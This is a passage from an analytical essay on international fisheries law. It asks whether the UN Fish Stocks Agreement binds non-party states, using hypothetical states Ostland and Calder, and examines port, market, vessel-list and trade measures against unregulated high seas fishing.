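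When a coastal State reports an offence, the flag State must investigate, take any action needed to remedy the situation, and tell the coastal State what it has done. ITLOS also held, by 18 votes to 2, that a flag State is not liable merely because one of its vessels broke the coastal State's rules, but is liable if it failed to exercise due diligence. If one of Calder's trawlers slipped into a West African zone at night, for instance, Calder would not be liable for that alone. It could be liable if it had no system for tracking the trawler and ignored repeated complaints.

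The opinion gives Ostland only limited support because it concerned fishing inside exclusive economic zones (Becker, 2017, *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Sub-regional Fisheries Commission (SRFC)*). In those zones, the coastal state has sovereign rights over the fish, and the Convention requires foreign fishermen to obey that state's laws. The Convention has no equivalent rule requiring every state's fishermen to obey a regional body on the high seas. Calder must control its trawlers with due diligence, but that duty does not settle which catch limits it must make them follow.

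The South China Sea award of 2016 has the same limit. In a case the Philippines brought under the Convention, an arbitral tribunal found that Chinese government vessels had tolerated Chinese fishing at Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal in May 2013. It held that China had not exercised due diligence to prevent the fishing, and had therefore failed to show due regard for the Philippines' fishing rights in its exclusive economic zone, contrary to Article 58(3) of the Convention. China took no part in the proceedings and rejects the award. The finding is relevant here because China is not a party to the Agreement, and the tribunal based the finding on the Convention.

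Another part of the award may be more useful to Ostland. The tribunal found that China had failed to prevent its fishermen from harvesting endangered species, including giant clams. It drew on the treaty that regulates trade in endangered species to decide what the Convention's general duty to protect the marine environment required. Ostland could ask a court to use the Agreement in the same way to interpret Articles 117 and 118. But the tribunal stressed that nearly every state, including China and the Philippines, had accepted the endangered species treaty. The Agreement has only 96 parties, and Calder has not joined it.

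ITLOS gave another advisory opinion in 2024, at the request of a group of small island states concerned about climate change. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment*, Articles 61 and 119 of the Convention require states to apply precautionary and ecosystem approaches when they conserve living resources. Articles 63(1) and 64(1) require them to consult in good faith with a view to adopting effective measures for shared stocks.

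The Convention's fisheries articles do not mention precaution, but Article 6 of the Agreement sets out a precautionary approach in detail. Precaution is the best example for supporters of a wide reading, because the Agreement helped to develop this standard, which now applies to non-parties through the Convention. However, states had also written precaution into many other environmental treaties by 2024, so the example does not show that the rest of the Agreement will come to apply to non-parties in the same way.

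In an earlier part of the opinion, unrelated to fishing, ITLOS (2024) explained how a general duty can bind states that have not accepted detailed rules on the same subject. It noted that customary law requires states to assess the environmental impact of planned activities. The Convention does not specify what an assessment must contain, and the Tribunal left this to each state's legislation. It also noted that a 2023 treaty on high seas biodiversity contains detailed rules on assessments. By analogy, Calder may have a firm duty to cooperate without having to cooperate in the particular way Article 8 sets out.

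The ICJ suggested a way to connect the two in its own advisory opinion on climate change, in July 2025. A state outside the climate treaties may in some instances meet its customary duties by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way. If it does not, it carries the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy customary law. If the same reasoning applied to fishing, the jack mackerel quota would still not bind Calder, but Calder would have to explain how its own catch limits conserved the stock, which would be difficult if it had set none.

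### The third-state rule and its exceptions

The case against binding Calder begins with the third-state rule. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Franckx traces the rule to Roman contract law and finds that it suited an international order of equal sovereigns, each bound only by what it had accepted. The rule is also part of customary law, so it protects states that never joined the Vienna Convention.

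The next four articles set out how a treaty can nevertheless affect an outside state.

Under Article 35, a treaty can create an obligation for an outside state if the parties intend it to and that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Calder's silence or attendance at meetings as an observer would not be enough. A letter in which Calder committed to following the regional body's quota might be enough, depending on its terms.

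Under Article 36, a treaty can give an outside state a right more easily than it can impose a duty. If the parties intend to give the state a right, its assent is presumed unless it indicates otherwise, but it must comply with the conditions attached to the right when exercising it. Calder might claim that Article 8(3) of the Agreement gives it a right to join the regional body, but it would first have to show that the parties meant to extend this right to non-parties. Even then, it could hardly claim membership while refusing the quota.

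Once an outside state has accepted an obligation, Article 37 generally prevents either side from revoking or changing it without the other's consent, unless they have agreed otherwise. A one-year undertaking would therefore be safer for Calder than one with no time limit.

Under Article 38, a rule in a treaty may still bind an outside state if it becomes customary law. Ostland would have to rely mainly on this exception, since Calder has promised nothing in writing. Ostland could also try to avoid the third-state rule by arguing that Calder has breached the Convention, which Calder did consent to.

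### Franckx's reading of the articles

Franckx examined the Agreement provision by provision in 2000 to see whether it created duties for non-parties. He did not rely on its title, because a 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining was also supposed to "implement" part of the Convention yet radically changed the rules in that part. He therefore sorted the provisions into those that repeat the Convention, those that develop it in keeping with its spirit, and those that depart from it. Moritaka Hayashi, who had proposed a similar division in 1995, observed that the provisions that depart from the Convention bind only the parties.

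Article 8(4), which bans access to regulated stocks, is the most important test. Franckx considers it new law. In his view, if it takes away a freedom to fish that states had under the Convention, only states that have accepted the Agreement have lost that freedom, even though the text refers simply to "States". Hayashi reached the same conclusion.

Franckx supports this with the southern bluefin tuna dispute between Australia, New Zealand and Japan, in which ITLOS made an interim order in August 1999. These three states were the only parties to the convention that managed the stock, and the Tribunal noted that catches by non-parties had risen considerably. Serdy, in *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now* (2011), cites anecdotal reports that Taiwanese vessels had moved onto grounds that Japanese vessels left after filling their quota. Yet the Tribunal only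 told the three governments to make further efforts to reach agreement with the other states and fishing entities. Judge Edward Laing doubted whether even this would do much good.

No judge suggested that the three could exclude outsiders under Article 8(4), although the judges knew of the Agreement. Ivan Shearer, an additional judge appointed for the case, called it an important set of standards. Franckx infers from this that Article 8(4) had not become customary law. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because the Agreement would not enter into force for another two years, the outsiders were not before the Tribunal, and the judges were dealing with an urgent request for temporary limits.

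Boarding is an easier case, because Article 21 refers to "another State Party" and so does not cover Calder's trawlers. Franckx also asked whether customary law might permit boarding where the Agreement does not. Customary law recognizes exceptions that include piracy and the slave trade, but only piracy allows another state to seize the ship and prosecute those aboard. In 1992 Italy's highest court rejected a customary right to intervene against foreign ships suspected of carrying drugs. Franckx thinks it extremely doubtful that fishing without a quota qualifies if drug trafficking does not.

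Tullio Treves, who also sat as a judge at ITLOS, added that states negotiate each exception to flag State jurisdiction with great care, which suggests that they want to prevent anyone from inferring a customary rule from it. André Tahindro likewise concluded that states cannot enforce the boarding rules against non-parties that have not consented to them.

Franckx applies the same approach to Article 23, which gives port States a right and a duty to support conservation measures. Hayashi and Tahindro deny that this article has become customary law. This question matters less to Calder than the one about boarding, because Calder's trawlers have no general right to enter Ostland's ports, and Ostland can close its ports to them without relying on the Agreement.

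Franckx concedes that the wording of the remaining provisions, Articles 8(3) and 17, seems to create duties for all states. He replies, quoting Peter Örebech and two co-authors, that "mere semantics cannot overcome" the rule that treaties bind only the states that ratify them. This defeats the argument that the word "States" extends the duties to non-members, because a treaty's wording cannot replace a state's consent.

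It does not defeat the argument from the Convention, because Calder consented to the Convention. Franckx replies to Orrego Vicuña that almost any new restriction could pass as a means of effective conservation. If that were enough, coastal States could upset the Convention's balance between their interests and those of distant fishing nations without further negotiation. The objection seems right for Article 8(4), which replaces a duty to negotiate with a loss of access. It is less persuasive for Article 17(1), which says a state outside a regional body must still cooperate in conserving the stock, because Calder already has that duty under the Convention.

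### How the final text treats non-parties

Article 33, the Agreement's only article devoted to non-parties, is addressed only to the parties. They must "encourage" non-parties to join the Agreement and to adopt laws consistent with it (Article 33(1)), and must take lawful measures to "deter" non-parties' vessels from undermining it (Article 33(2)). Parties would have little need to encourage Calder to adopt consistent laws if the Agreement already required Calder to. Laurent Lucchini and Michel Voelckel, whom Franckx quotes, called Article 33(2) a general and evasive formula. The Antarctic Treaty contains a similar provision, which Ian Brownlie read as a clear admission that the treaty does not itself bind non-parties.

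An earlier draft, submitted by Ecuador alone, would have treated non-parties differently. It appears as document A/CONF.164/L.44 in the United Nations' *Presentation of the Working Paper for a Draft Convention on the Conservation* (1994). Ecuador based it on the chairman's negotiating text, a draft by Argentina, Canada, Chile, Iceland and New Zealand, and other papers, including one it wrote with Chile, Colombia and Peru. Ecuador said it wanted to give delegations a complete alternative to compare with the chairman's text, not to replace it.

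The heading of Article 19 in Ecuador's draft, "Obligations of non-parties", is misleading because the article concerns states outside a regional body. Those states would have had to ensure that their vessels did not fish contrary to the body's rules, and could not have licensed them to fish anywhere in its regulatory area. Article 17(2) of the final Agreement is narrower and covers only the stocks for which the body has adopted measures. Ecuador's draft could also cause confusion because "State Party" meant a party either to the global treaty or to a regional one, as appropriate. The Agreement deals with non-members of regional bodies in Article 17 and with non-parties separately in Article 33.

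Article 49 of Ecuador's draft would have applied to Calder. Under it, non-parties to the treaty itself "shall refrain from fishing regulated stocks in any manner that undermines the effectiveness" of its conservation measures. The Agreement has no counterpart to this article, but Article 48 of the draft, on encouraging non-parties to join and to adopt consistent laws, survives almost word for word in Article 33(1).

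| Subject | Ecuador's draft of 1994 | Agreement of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| States outside a regional body | Article 19: no licences to fish in its regulatory area | Article 17(2): no authorization to fish stocks under its measures |
| Persuading non-parties to the treaty | Article 48: parties encourage them to join and adopt consistent laws | Article 33(1): the same |
| Fishing by non-parties to the treaty | Article 49: non-parties refrain from undermining the measures | No equivalent duty |
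| Response to non-parties' vessels | Article 50: parties exchange information and act to prevent or halt violations | Article 33(2): parties take lawful measures to deter activities that undermine the Agreement |

This comparison strengthens Franckx's case, though the draft came from one delegation and does not show how others received Article 49. Negotiators may have objected to the duty itself, or they may have thought it useless to command states that the treaty would not bind. Either way, they had a draft that openly addressed non-parties and adopted a text that did not, so it is difficult to believe that they meant to impose the same duty through the word "States" in Article 8.

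### What non-parties have said and done since 2000

Treaty rules can become customary law after their adoption, so the negotiators' intentions in 1995 do not settle what binds Calder today. The usual test comes from the ICJ's *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969. State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, it must include the practice of specially affected states, and states must follow it because they believe the law requires it. For high seas fishing, the specially affected states clearly include those with large distant-water fleets, above all China.

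Some practice supports Ostland's position. The General Assembly adopts a resolution on sustainable fisheries every year, usually without a vote. These resolutions urge states that fish straddling or highly migratory stocks to join the competent regional body, agree to apply its measures or, failing that, ensure that their vessels are not authorized to fish those stocks. This is close to the language of Articles 8 and 17, and the resolutions do not confine it to parties. But the resolutions only urge states to do these things and do not declare that they are legally obliged to do them.

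Some non-parties have rejected broader readings of these texts. Argentina has repeatedly joined the consensus while stating that the resolution cannot make the Agreement binding on states that have not consented to it. Such statements are evidence against a customary rule. They may also protect Argentina if such a rule emerges later, because a state that objects persistently while a rule is forming can claim exemption from it. Franckx notes that some scholars doubt that persistent objectors should keep this exemption.

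Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico and Peru submitted a joint paper to the Agreement's first review conference in May 2006. Serdy cites the paper as a sign that these governments still held a view of the Agreement that Orrego Vicuña had tried to correct. Chile and Ecuador have since changed position, and both acceded in 2016. Ecuador, which had proposed a duty for non-parties in 1994, had stayed outside the resulting treaty for more than two decades.

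Governments also accepted in 2001 that fishing outside a regional body's rules may be lawful. FAO's international plan of action on IUU fishing defines unregulated fishing to include fishing by a non-member's vessel that contravenes a regional body's measures, but adds that some unregulated fishing may not violate international law. This caveat would make little sense if every state already had a duty to follow regional measures or stay away. The plan is voluntary, and governments may have changed their views since, but it shows that they did not think the ban on access bound every state when the Agreement was about to enter into force.

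Many non-parties have accepted similar duties by joining regional bodies. China belongs to the bodies for the Western and Central Pacific, the North Pacific and the South Pacific. Peru belongs to the South Pacific body and Malaysia to the Indian Ocean body. If most states with an interest in a stock join the body that manages it, they may come to regard joining as legally required.

The *North Sea* judgment makes this harder to prove. A state that follows a quota because it has joined the body that set it is performing a treaty obligation, so its conduct is little evidence of what it would feel bound to do as a non-member. China's membership in the North Pacific, for example, does not show that China would feel obliged to leave alone a stock managed elsewhere by a body it had not joined. The claims of full implementation that non-parties made in the UN Secretary-General's 2003 survey have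 a similar weakness, because a state can follow a rule without accepting that it must.

The evidence would be stronger if a non-party recalled its vessels from a stock and cited a legal duty as its reason, or accepted another state's complaint that it had breached one. Serdy found in 2011 that Articles 8 and 17 came close to the limits on entry that high seas fisheries need, but had not yet become customary law. He blamed this partly on the regional bodies' self-serving demands on newcomers.

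### The duty to cooperate and the ban on access

Whether a duty in the Agreement binds a non-party depends on the duty and on which treaties the state has accepted. Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the duties alike. DeLone's claim that Article 8(4) ended free riding is hard to defend, and so would be the opposite claim that a non-party may fish as it likes.

| Duty | Non-party that has accepted the Convention | State outside both treaties |
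|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in conserving a high seas stock | Yes, under Articles 117 and 118 | Probably, under customary law |
| Control its own fishing vessels with due diligence | Yes, though courts have applied this mainly to other states' zones | Probably |
| Leave a regulated stock alone unless it joins the regional body or applies its measures | Probably not | Probably not |
| Accept boarding under Article 21 | No | No |

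The table assumes that the state has not joined a regional body whose own treaty goes further.

Ostland's best complaint would therefore be that Calder has breached the Convention, not Article 8(4). Ostland could show that it invited Calder to negotiate, that Calder did not reply, and that the six trawlers fish without any catch limit, reporting or scientific advice. On those facts Calder has probably breached the Convention, although it has no duty to accept the regional quota. Calder could cure the breach by consulting in good faith and setting a defensible limit of its own, even if the members considered it too high.

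The complaint weakens as Calder's conduct improves. Suppose Calder offers to limit its catch to 2,000 tonnes, shares its data and attends every meeting, but the members refuse to give it more than 200 tonnes. Under the Agreement, a party in this position would have to accept the measures or stop fishing the stock. Under the Convention alone, Calder can reasonably argue that it has cooperated and may keep fishing. The ban on access therefore adds most when an outsider negotiates seriously but does not agree, which is also when the third-state rule gives a non-party the most protection.

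A court could settle much of this by deciding whether Articles 116 to 119 of the Convention allow a state to license fishing on a regulated stock when it has neither joined the regional body nor agreed to its measures. An advisory opinion could answer the question without a lawsuit against a particular state. As Becker explains, the 2015 opinion confirmed that the full ITLOS can give such opinions, which had been controversial. The West African commission could make its request because its members' treaty provided for one. A regional body whose treaty has a similar provision could ask about the high seas. Calder would not be bound by the opinion but would find it hard to ignore.

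Without a ruling, a change in the law would have to come from governments with large fleets. If China and other non-parties began to treat fishing outside regional measures as unlawful for everyone, including themselves, the case for a customary rule would be much stronger. Franckx doubted that custom was suited to developing rules as technical as those in the Agreement. He thought more ratifications, especially by states that fish the high seas, were the only realistic way to extend its new principles. Even if China ratified, a vessel owner could still try to register the vessel in one of the remaining non-party states.

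## Shutting outsiders out through ports, markets and vessel lists

Ostland can respond to the six trawlers without first proving that Calder has broken the law. The trawlers have to refuel, land their catch and find a buyer, and members of the regional body control many of the ports and markets where they could do so. If the members turn the trawlers away, Calder keeps whatever right it has to license them, but the owners may no longer earn anything from the licences.

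On this view, members need not bind outsiders if they can make fishing outside the rules unprofitable. According to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing*, an international coalition of fisheries associations urged the World Trade Organization (WTO) to support trade measures. The coalition considers them very effective against flags of convenience, which are registers that accept foreign owners and barely supervise them. Governments took a similar position in FAO's (2001) plan of action on IUU fishing, which Doulman describes as a "tool kit". Under paragraph 70, trade measures may be necessary to reduce or remove the economic incentive for such fishing.

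### The duty to deter

Article 17(4) of the Agreement requires members of a regional body to exchange information about non-members' vessels that fish its stocks, and to take measures to deter those vessels from undermining its conservation measures. Article 33(2) gives parties a similar duty towards the vessels of non-parties such as Calder. Once a vessel has undermined the measures, Article 20(7) allows but does not require members that are parties to act to keep it from fishing on the region's high seas until its flag State takes appropriate action.

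None of these articles specifies how to deter a vessel. Franckx cites David Anderson, who read Article 33(2) as including a ban on landing fish caught contrary to agreed measures. Any method members choose must be consistent with international law, so the duty to deter gives Ostland no power to seize a Calder trawler on the high seas.

Article 23 gives port States a right and a duty to support conservation measures. They may inspect the documents, gear and catch of fishing vessels that enter their ports voluntarily. They may also ban landings and transshipments (transfers of fish between vessels) where "it has been established" that the catch undermined conservation measures on the high seas. Those words seem to require proof, but Article 23(4) preserves each State's sovereignty over its ports, and a government can rely on that sovereignty to act on weaker evidence.

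The negotiators adapted Article 23 from a provision of the Convention that lets port States act against ships that pollute the high seas. Franckx reports that several delegations criticized extending the provision from pollution to fishing, and that the text changed substantially before they accepted it.

### Why a closed port imposes no treaty duty

Calder's trawlers have no general right to enter Ostland's ports, because a port lies in a state's internal waters, where the state is sovereign. Ostland can also set conditions for entry. A 1923 convention opened its parties' seaports to each other's merchant ships, but it excluded fishing vessels and their catches. Chile reaffirmed its sovereign right to deny entry when it ratified a later treaty on port measures, in a declaration reproduced in tralac's *Agreement on Port State Measures status as at 29 March 2016* (2016).

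Suppose Ostland accepts jack mackerel only from vessels that can show they fished within the regional quota. This condition applies only to vessels that want to use Ostland's port, and it does not change Calder's legal duties. Franckx therefore sees no conflict with the third-state rule, and calls a ban on landings "a far cry from imposing legal obligations on third states".

Markets work in much the same way. No state has a general right to sell fish in another state's market, although trade treaties often grant that right. Calder can therefore complain about an import ban under those treaties but not under the third-state rule.

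Calder could reply that if every useful port and market is closed to its fish, the quota binds it in practice. That is a fair description economically, and the members intend it, but international law allows a good deal of economic pressure. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had not breached the customary rule against intervention by cutting off trade and aid to Nicaragua.

### Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing

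Governments often speak of IUU fishing as if it were a single offence, but FAO's plan of action defines each part separately.

**Illegal fishing** breaks a rule that applies to the vessel or its flag State. It includes fishing in a State's waters without permission or against that State's laws, and fishing on the high seas by a member's vessel in breach of regional measures that bind the member. It also includes other violations of national law or international obligations, including commitments made by cooperating non-members.

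**Unreported fishing** is fishing that a vessel has not reported, or has misreported, to national authorities in breach of national law. In an area managed by a regional body, it also covers catches that a vessel fails to report, or misreports, contrary to the body's procedures.

**Unregulated fishing** in such an area is fishing by a non-member's vessel, a fishing entity or a vessel without nationality in a way that does not conform to the regional body's measures. Where no measures exist for an area or stock, it is fishing that is inconsistent with states' duties under international law to conserve living resources.

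| Example | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A member's trawler exceeds its quota | Illegal | The quota binds its flag State |
| A member's trawler leaves 160 tonnes out of its catch report | Unreported, and usually illegal | The regional body requires a full report |
| Calder's trawlers fish for jack mackerel without a quota | Unregulated | Calder is a non-member |
| The *Corvina* does the same under Meridia's flag | Unregulated, and probably illegal | Meridia is a non-member but must respect Article 17(2) of the Agreement |

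The table shows why outsiders' vessels so often count as unregulated. Calder never accepted the quota, so its trawlers cannot fish illegally merely by exceeding it. But if Calder kept its trawlers within the regional body's measures, their fishing would not count as unregulated.

The plan accepts that some unregulated fishing may be lawful and may not call for any of its measures. Calder can therefore accept that its trawlers' fishing is unregulated and still dispute whether the measures should apply to them.

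### The Northwest Atlantic presumption

Regional bodies usually cannot prove where an outsider's vessel caught each fish in its hold. The master has the logbook and position records, and has little reason to share them. In September 1997 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) responded by shifting the burden of proof. Suppose Calder also sends a trawler, the *Petrel*, to catch Greenland halibut there. Under NAFO's *Scheme to Promote Compliance by Non-Contracting Party Vessels* (1997), the case would proceed as follows:

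1. A member's patrol sees the *Petrel* fishing. The scheme now presumes that the trawler is undermining the organization's measures.
2. The member reports the sighting to the secretariat and tries to warn the *Petrel* about the presumption.
3. The secretariat informs every member within one business day, and Calder as soon as possible.
4. Inspectors may board the *Petrel* at sea if the master consents.
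5. If the *Petrel* enters a member's port, officials must inspect its documents, logbooks, gear and catch before it can land or transship any fish.
6. If they find Greenland halibut, every member's ports must refuse the *Petrel*'s fish unless it proves that it caught the halibut outside the regulated area.

Members must also prevent their own vessels from taking fish from the *Petrel* at sea. If another non-member vessel transships fish with it, even outside the regulated area, the presumption extends to that vessel.

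The proof required depends on the species. For a first group, including cod, redfish, Greenland halibut and shrimp, the vessel must show that it fished elsewhere. For a second group, including haddock, herring and mackerel, it need only show that it followed the organization's measures. A non-member's vessel that caught cod in the area therefore could not land it in a member's port, even if it had obeyed every rule on gear and seasons. For the first group, the members came close to imposing the ban on access in Article 8(4) of the Agreement, four years before the Agreement entered into force and without claiming that the ban bound anyone.

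NAFO's record of the drafting discussions lists the proposal to make the vessel rebut the presumption and a suggestion to consider Article 17 of the Agreement. The final scheme did not need Article 17, because the members were regulating their own ports. Members later widened the grounds for suspicion. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1386/2007* (2007), which put NAFO's rules into EU law, covered non-members' vessels sighted in the area or identified by other means.

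The presumption is harsh on a vessel that fished elsewhere but kept poor records. That may be acceptable when the penalty is a refused landing, because the owner can avoid that by keeping better records or using another port. It would be harder to defend if the penalty were a fine or the loss of the ship.

### Getting on and off a vessel list

Most regional bodies now keep vessel lists, which can affect a ship for years, whereas a sighting leads to action against one fishing trip. The Commonwealth's *Fairer Fishing?* cites the Pacific commission's 2007 measure, which provides for a list of vessels "presumed" to have carried out IUU fishing. Listing is therefore an administrative decision, not a criminal conviction.

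Procedures vary, but usually a member first sends evidence to the secretariat, such as photographs, satellite positions or a port inspection report. The secretariat puts the vessel on a draft list and invites the flag State to respond. A compliance committee then reviews the evidence and recommends a provisional list, and the members adopt the final list at their annual meeting. Calder can submit a defence of the *Petrel*, but as a non-member it has no vote. A member whose vessel is on the draft list has more protection, because many regional bodies decide by consensus and one objection can block a listing.

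Members typically bar a listed vessel from their ports, deny it a licence to fish in their waters and refuse to register it. They also forbid their own vessels to supply it or exchange fish with it, and forbid their companies to charter it. Several regional bodies copy each other's lists, so the *Petrel* could lose access to ports in the South Atlantic because of what it did off Newfoundland.

A vessel normally leaves the list when its flag State shows that it has punished the offence adequately and can control the vessel in future, or when the vessel has a genuinely new owner. FAO's plan sets a similar ownership test for when a flag State considers registering a ship with a bad record. The new owner must provide evidence that the previous owner or operator has no remaining legal, beneficial or financial interest in the ship, and no control over it. Without this test, an owner could clear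 a ship's record through a sham sale.

### Refusing entry and services in port

A vessel list is more effective when ports outside the region also act on it. According to the US *Senate Treaty Document 112-4*, states had begun to restrict port access on their own and through regional bodies before they concluded negotiations on a global treaty in August 2009. That treaty, FAO's Port State Measures Agreement, entered into force in 2016. By 7 September 2026 it had 86 parties, most recently Moldova, according to FAO. They represent 110 FAO members because the European Union counts as one party. The treaty now binds almost three quarters of coastal states, and inspectors check vessels more than 22,000 times a year in nearly 700 designated ports.

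A foreign fishing vessel must request entry in advance and give details of its identity, owner, licences, transshipments and catch. If the port State has sufficient proof of IUU fishing, it must refuse entry. The treaty names a regional body's vessel list as the main example of such proof. The port State may still admit a listed vessel solely to inspect it and take other action at least as effective as refusal.

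A listed vessel that is in port for any reason cannot land, transship, package or process fish there. It also cannot refuel, resupply, undergo maintenance or use a dry dock. The port must still provide services essential to the crew's health or the ship's safety, and the treaty does not prevent a ship in distress from entering.

The treaty also affects vessels that no regional body has listed. Suppose one of Calder's jack mackerel trawlers reaches another country's port with a valid Calder licence. The port State can ask Calder to confirm that the trawler caught its fish in line with the regional body's requirements. Calder cannot truthfully do so, because the trawler had no quota. If Calder doesn't confirm the catch within a reasonable time, the port State must deny the trawler use of the port.

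The treaty makes an exception for port States outside a regional body. A port State that applies the treaty does not thereby recognize a body it has not joined, or become bound by that body's decisions. It may rely on this to disregard a vessel list it considers unjustified. The exception weakens the system, but it probably made the treaty easier to accept for governments that distrust particular regional bodies.

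### Documents that follow the fish

Port controls do not track fish after landing. The Port State Measures Agreement generally exempts container ships that carry only previously landed fish. Calder's trawlers could therefore land jack mackerel in the port of a state outside the treaty, pack it in containers and ship it to Ostland as ordinary cargo.

A catch documentation scheme requires papers for the fish as well as the vessel. The flag State certifies who caught the fish, where and how much. Officials confirm the weight at landing, each later exporter adds its own details, and the importing country rejects any consignment whose papers are missing or do not match. The Antarctic commission introduced such a scheme for toothfish in 2000, and the commissions for Atlantic tunas and southern bluefin tuna later adopted their own.

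Calder would then have to choose between certifying a catch that it knows breaches the regional measures and leaving its trawlers with fish they cannot sell in participating markets. A dishonest or careless flag State might certify the catch anyway. Importers can detect some false certificates by comparing them with vessel positions and landing records, or by checking whether their combined tonnage exceeds a plausible catch. It is much harder to detect a few tonnes of uncertified fish that a factory has mixed with a certified batch.

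### The European Union's yellow and red cards

Since January 2010 the European Union has required most imports of wild-caught marine fish to have a catch certificate validated by the flag State. It also assesses the governments that validate the certificates, and can issue a card to a country that fails in its international duties as a flag, port, coastal or market State, whether or not that country belongs to the relevant regional body.

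The European Commission first raises its concerns with a country informally. If that fails, it issues a yellow card, a formal warning that lists the shortcomings and sets a period for correcting them, typically six months at first. Trade continues during this period. The Commission can lift the card, extend the period or issue a red card, which identifies the country as non-cooperating. EU countries then refuse fish caught by vessels under that country's flag.

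The Council, which represents the EU's member governments, can then place the country on a formal list. Listing also stops EU businesses from buying or chartering the country's fishing vessels, and EU owners from moving their vessels to its register. In March 2014 the Council listed Belize, Cambodia and Guinea, and it removed Belize that December.

Unlike a vessel listing, a red card penalizes the whole fleet. If Calder exports large amounts of legally caught tuna to Europe, a red card could cost it far more than the jack mackerel is worth. This gives the tuna companies a reason to press their government to control the other trawlers. But the red card also penalizes those companies for conduct they may have had no part in. A country that sells little fish to Europe has less to lose from a red card.

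### Withdrawing subsidies

The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since 15 September 2025, bars governments that have accepted it from subsidizing a vessel or operator engaged in IUU fishing. The ban applies once a coastal State, the flag State or a regional body has determined, under its own procedures, that such fishing took place. It lasts at least as long as the resulting sanction or the vessel's listing by a regional body, whichever is longer.

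If Calder has accepted the WTO agreement, a regional body's decision to list the *Petrel* can therefore require Calder to stop paying for the trawler's fuel, even if Calder does not belong to that body. Calder is bound because it consented to the WTO agreement, much as Meridia consented to boarding when it joined the Fish Stocks Agreement. If Calder has not accepted the WTO agreement, it can go on paying.

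The WTO agreement also restricts subsidies for fishing overfished stocks and bans them for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body covers. AP's *WTO global agreement aimed at reducing overfishing takes effect* (2025) reported that 112 of the WTO's 166 members had accepted it by the day the agreement entered into force. They included China, the United States and the European Union, but not India or Indonesia.

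Governments are still negotiating a second set of rules, on subsidies that build up excess fishing capacity. Redden, Draper and Henderson-Redden warn in The Maritime Executive's *Three Countries Could Scuttle WTO's Fishing-Subsidy Limit Agreement* that the whole agreement could end if governments do not agree on these rules by 15 September 2029. At a ministerial conference in Cameroon, governments pledged to finish by mid-2028.

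### How large the penalty must be

The earlier example of ten states shows roughly how large a penalty these tools must impose. If *n* other states restrain themselves, a state that joins them ends up with *n* + 1 − 3, or *n* − 2. A free rider facing a penalty *p* ends up with *n* − *p*. Staying out is therefore worse whenever *p* is greater than 2, however many others take part.

With nine others inside, for example, a penalty of 3 leaves the free rider with 6, one less than it would get by joining.

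A penalty that only sometimes takes effect must be larger to deter free riding. If closed ports and markets catch the free rider half the time, the loss must exceed 4 each time it is caught, or 8 if they catch it only a quarter of the time.

Whether trade measures work also depends on which trade the members can block. The free rider's extra catch is worth 3, so measures against that catch alone must destroy more than two thirds of its value. A red card can work with a much smaller proportional loss because it affects all the state's fish exports. If those exports earn 40 a year, losing a tenth of that costs the state 4.

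The penalty must also end when the state stops free riding, so slow delisting can defeat the purpose of a list. If Calder's vessels stayed on the list for years after it joined the regional body, Calder would face the penalty whether it was a member or not, and would again gain 2 by free riding.

This calculation treats a state and its vessel owners as a single actor, but the owner of the *Petrel* bears most of the loss when a port refuses its catch. A government that earns only a registration fee from the vessel may not care, though the owner may still decide to stop fishing. The calculation also omits the cost to the states that impose the penalty. A port that turns away trawlers loses landing fees and fuel sales, while everyone shares the benefit of a healthier stock, so port States are tempted to free ride on each other's enforcement.

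### Legal limits

Article 23(1) forbids port States to discriminate "in form or in fact" against the vessels of any state. Ostland may refuse the *Petrel* because of how it fished, but would struggle to justify the refusal if it accepted equally harmful catches from its allies. The Northwest Atlantic presumption is open to this objection because it covers only non-members. The members can answer that their own vessels already accept inspection at sea and report their catches, so the two groups are not in the same position. That defence is weaker if members do not punish their own offenders.

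The proportionality rule in Article 21(16) of the Agreement applies here as it does to boarding, so a permanent ban for one late catch report would be hard to defend. Article 34 also forbids parties to abuse their rights. The Port State Measures Agreement requires a port State to withdraw a denial of port use if the grounds prove wrong, and to tell owners about any appeal or compensation available under national law, but it does not require national law to provide either.

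If Calder belongs to the WTO, import bans must also comply with WTO rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally prohibits import bans and requires equal treatment of like products from different members. Article XX(g) exempts measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources if the importing state also restricts its own production or consumption. Even then, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as disguised protection.

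WTO judges applied these rules to an American ban on shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that living animals can be exhaustible natural resources, but ruled against the United States over how it had applied the ban. The United States had demanded essentially the same programme from every exporting country, and had negotiated seriously with some governments but not others. After it made its rules more flexible and tried in good faith to negotiate, the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure in 2001.

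By analogy, Ostland could best defend a ban on Calder's jack mackerel if Ostland limited its own catch, acted under a decision of the regional body, and had first offered Calder talks and a chance to show that Calder's limits were equally effective. A ban on Calder's steel would be much harder to justify under Article XX(g), because steel has no connection with the stock. Port closures can also raise trade questions. The European Union brought a WTO complaint over Chile's refusal to let EU swordfish vessels unload, but no panel ruled on it.

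FAO's plan of action is stricter than the GATT in some respects. Under paragraph 66, states should use trade measures only in exceptional circumstances, after other measures have failed and after consulting the states concerned, and should avoid unilateral ones. The plan is voluntary, so it does not make the EU's cards unlawful, but it gives carded countries an argument against them. The EU can reply that it enforces duties these countries already have, and that its catch certificates apply to every exporter. The Commonwealth's comparison gives the EU some support by matching parts of the EU regulation with vessel lists and non-member schemes that regional bodies had already adopted.

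### Ways around the barriers

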